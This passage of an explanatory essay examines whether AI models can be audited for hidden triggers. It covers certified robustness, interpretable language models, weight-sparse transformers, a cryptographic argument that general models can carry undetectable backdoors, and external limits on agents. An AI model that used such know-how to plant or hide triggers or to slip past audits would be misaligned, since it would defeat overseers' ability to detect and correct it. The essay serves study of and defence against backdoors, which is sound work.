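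The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Hu and colleagues reach 92.7 percent accuracy with synthetic images added to the training data, while ordinary networks exceed 99 percent. They certify 81.7 percent of the images at a distance of 36/255, but only 55.8 percent at three times that distance.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) attributes the difficulty to limited capacity, which keeps Lipschitz networks from learning large margins. Larger networks help. On 400 of ImageNet's classes, Hu and colleagues made a network four times as wide, which raised accuracy from 40.5 to 51.7 percent and the share of images they could certify at a distance of 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. These gains required about 16 times as many weights.

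A trigger that slightly changes every pixel requires a different certificate, which lowers accuracy even more. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* lists three methods that certify CIFAR-10 decisions when every color value may change by up to 8 steps out of 255. Their networks classify between 49 and 52 percent of pictures correctly and certify about 35 percent. The paper's own network, which has no such certificate, correctly classifies 81.6 percent of ordinary pictures, but attacks of that size reduce this to 21.0 percent.

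### Language models

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. An ordinary transformer turns the text into an internal state h, a list of numbers from which the last layer predicts words. Steerling-8B first splits that state into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

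Here k is the contribution of named concepts, u is the contribution of unnamed concepts that the model learned, and ε is the remainder. The last layer is linear, so a reader can see exactly how much each concept contributed to a given word's score.

On seven standard tests, Steerling-8B averages 51.6, compared with 60.0 for LLaMA3 8B and 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B. The design accounts for only part of this gap, because the other models trained with at least twice as much computation. In controlled comparisons of smaller models, adding the concept module only slightly changed how fast performance improved with computation. Madsen and colleagues conclude that readability carries a small, fixed penalty.

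The design doesn't restrict what the model can compute, however. Since ε is defined as h − k − u, the three parts always add up to h, and the last layer receives what it would receive in an ordinary transformer. Steerling-8B can therefore contain any trigger that an ordinary transformer can. Named and unnamed concepts account for 88 percent of the output on average, but the share could be much lower on a rare input. Removing ε would restrict what the model can compute, but *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy because they can discard information the chosen concepts don't cover.

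In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the weights instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, and searched for the smallest part of the network that could do each one. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

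The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string. A second circuit, which closes nested lists, revealed a hidden behavior that nobody had planted. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and that stray brackets in a comment would raise it. Both caused errors in the model, and long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

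That is good evidence that sparse models are easier to read, but it doesn't guarantee that an audit would find a hidden behavior. Each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time and explained only one chosen task. Sparse models can also still implement cryptography. A two-input logic gate needs only a few nonzero weights, so a signature check is naturally sparse. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. But every gate in a signature check also has a simple explanation, and finding a valid signature is still infeasible.

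Weight-sparse transformers aren't competitive because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

### An argument from generality

Better designs might close these gaps, but there is reason to doubt that any auditable class could include a general-purpose model. The argument combines known theorems with assumptions about what such models can do, and nobody has proved it as a whole:

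1. A useful general-purpose model can carry out an algorithm that someone gives it.
2. A class of models that can do this includes some that compute pseudorandom functions, with the secret key written into the model or its standing instructions.
3. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn such a class from examples.
4. If indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) also exists and the class can run obfuscated programs, no efficient defender can flag random triggers in all its members.

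Requiring a model to carry out algorithms already rules out most auditable classes. For example, no linear rule, monotone model, polynomial of degree 10 or decision tree of practical size can determine for every string of 100 bits whether it contains an odd number of 1s. Decision diagrams can, but Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that diagrams with a fixed order of tests need exponential size to multiply numbers. Tight limits on sensitivity are also a problem, because changing one character of a program can completely change its result. A restricted model could do more if it ran repeatedly and stored intermediate results, but the auditor would then have to check the whole system, which could be as unrestricted as any program.

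Real models carry out algorithms imperfectly. If a model gets each step right 99.99 percent of the time, it has a 37 percent chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake. Frequent mistakes would weaken the argument because they might reveal the secret key. A system that writes the algorithm as code and runs it can avoid most of these mistakes.

Someone can make an honest general model compute a pseudorandom function without changing its weights, by giving it standing instructions that contain a program and a key. An auditor who reads the instructions can see the key, but a learner who works only from examples can't.

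Some of the defenses that Christiano and colleagues found involve no learning, so a class that is hard to learn may still be defensible. The argument relies on obfuscation to rule out defenses that read the model. This is its weakest step, because obfuscation is still impractical and the theorem covers circuits whose size can grow as fast as any polynomial, while a real transformer has a fixed size. Even if the theorem applied, there might still be a defense that works for a particular useful model.

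### Restricting how models are written

A designer could allow every function but restrict how it is written. The designer would accept that general models can compute pseudorandom functions and try to exclude obfuscated programs. No function would be lost, because every obfuscated program is made from an ordinary program that computes the same function.

It is hard to define an acceptable way of writing programs that a machine can check. A short, readable interpreter can load an obfuscated program as a table of numbers, and every line of the interpreter would pass inspection. A rule against long, unexplained tables would stop this, but it would also exclude language models, because their weights are such a table. Even for Boolean formulas, which are much simpler, nobody knows whether an efficient defender can flag every random trigger.

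Requiring a proof with each model avoids the need to define which ways of writing a model are acceptable. This works for a program that adds binary numbers, because everyone agrees on what it should do, but nobody can yet write a comparable specification for a general assistant. This approach shows that generality and auditability might be compatible, though no existing format achieves both.

### Auditing only the decisions that matter

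A model that decides on loans doesn't have to follow arbitrary instructions, so the argument from generality doesn't apply to it, even if that argument is entirely correct. For tabular data, it is already practical for a bank to use a general-purpose model to clean its data, write code and propose a loan model, then audit the small additive model that results.

It works less well when a decision depends on a photograph or a letter, because the network that turns these into features can contain the trigger. The bank must also know in advance which decisions matter. A software agent may take thousands of small actions, any of which could do damage. A simple rule outside the agent can limit some of that damage. If a rule caps total payments at $1,000 a day, and the agent can't change or bypass it, the agent can't pay out more than that, whatever hidden behavior it has. The rule doesn't prevent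 other harm, such as leaking customers' records.

Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal. They would link it to an ordinary model by learning to translate between the two models' internal states. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to write a single mark. The approach is promising, but the sparse model learns from examples of the chosen tasks, so it may not reproduce a trigger that never appears in them.

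### Ordinary training is not an adversary

The argument from generality covers every model a class contains, including those that training is unlikely to find. Kaneko's language models, for example, never learned the trigger rule with a random key. If ordinary training rarely produces functions with secret keys, an honest developer may never face a cryptographic trigger. The hidden behaviors that training does produce may have causes a person can understand, as the bracket-counting error did.

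This reply helps only people who trust the whole training process. A supplier who edits the weights or chooses the random numbers is an adversary, even if the training algorithm is harmless. Even with honest training, there may be no practical detection method. Gao and colleagues found the bracket-counting error in a small model, after choosing the task and studying its circuit in detail. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.
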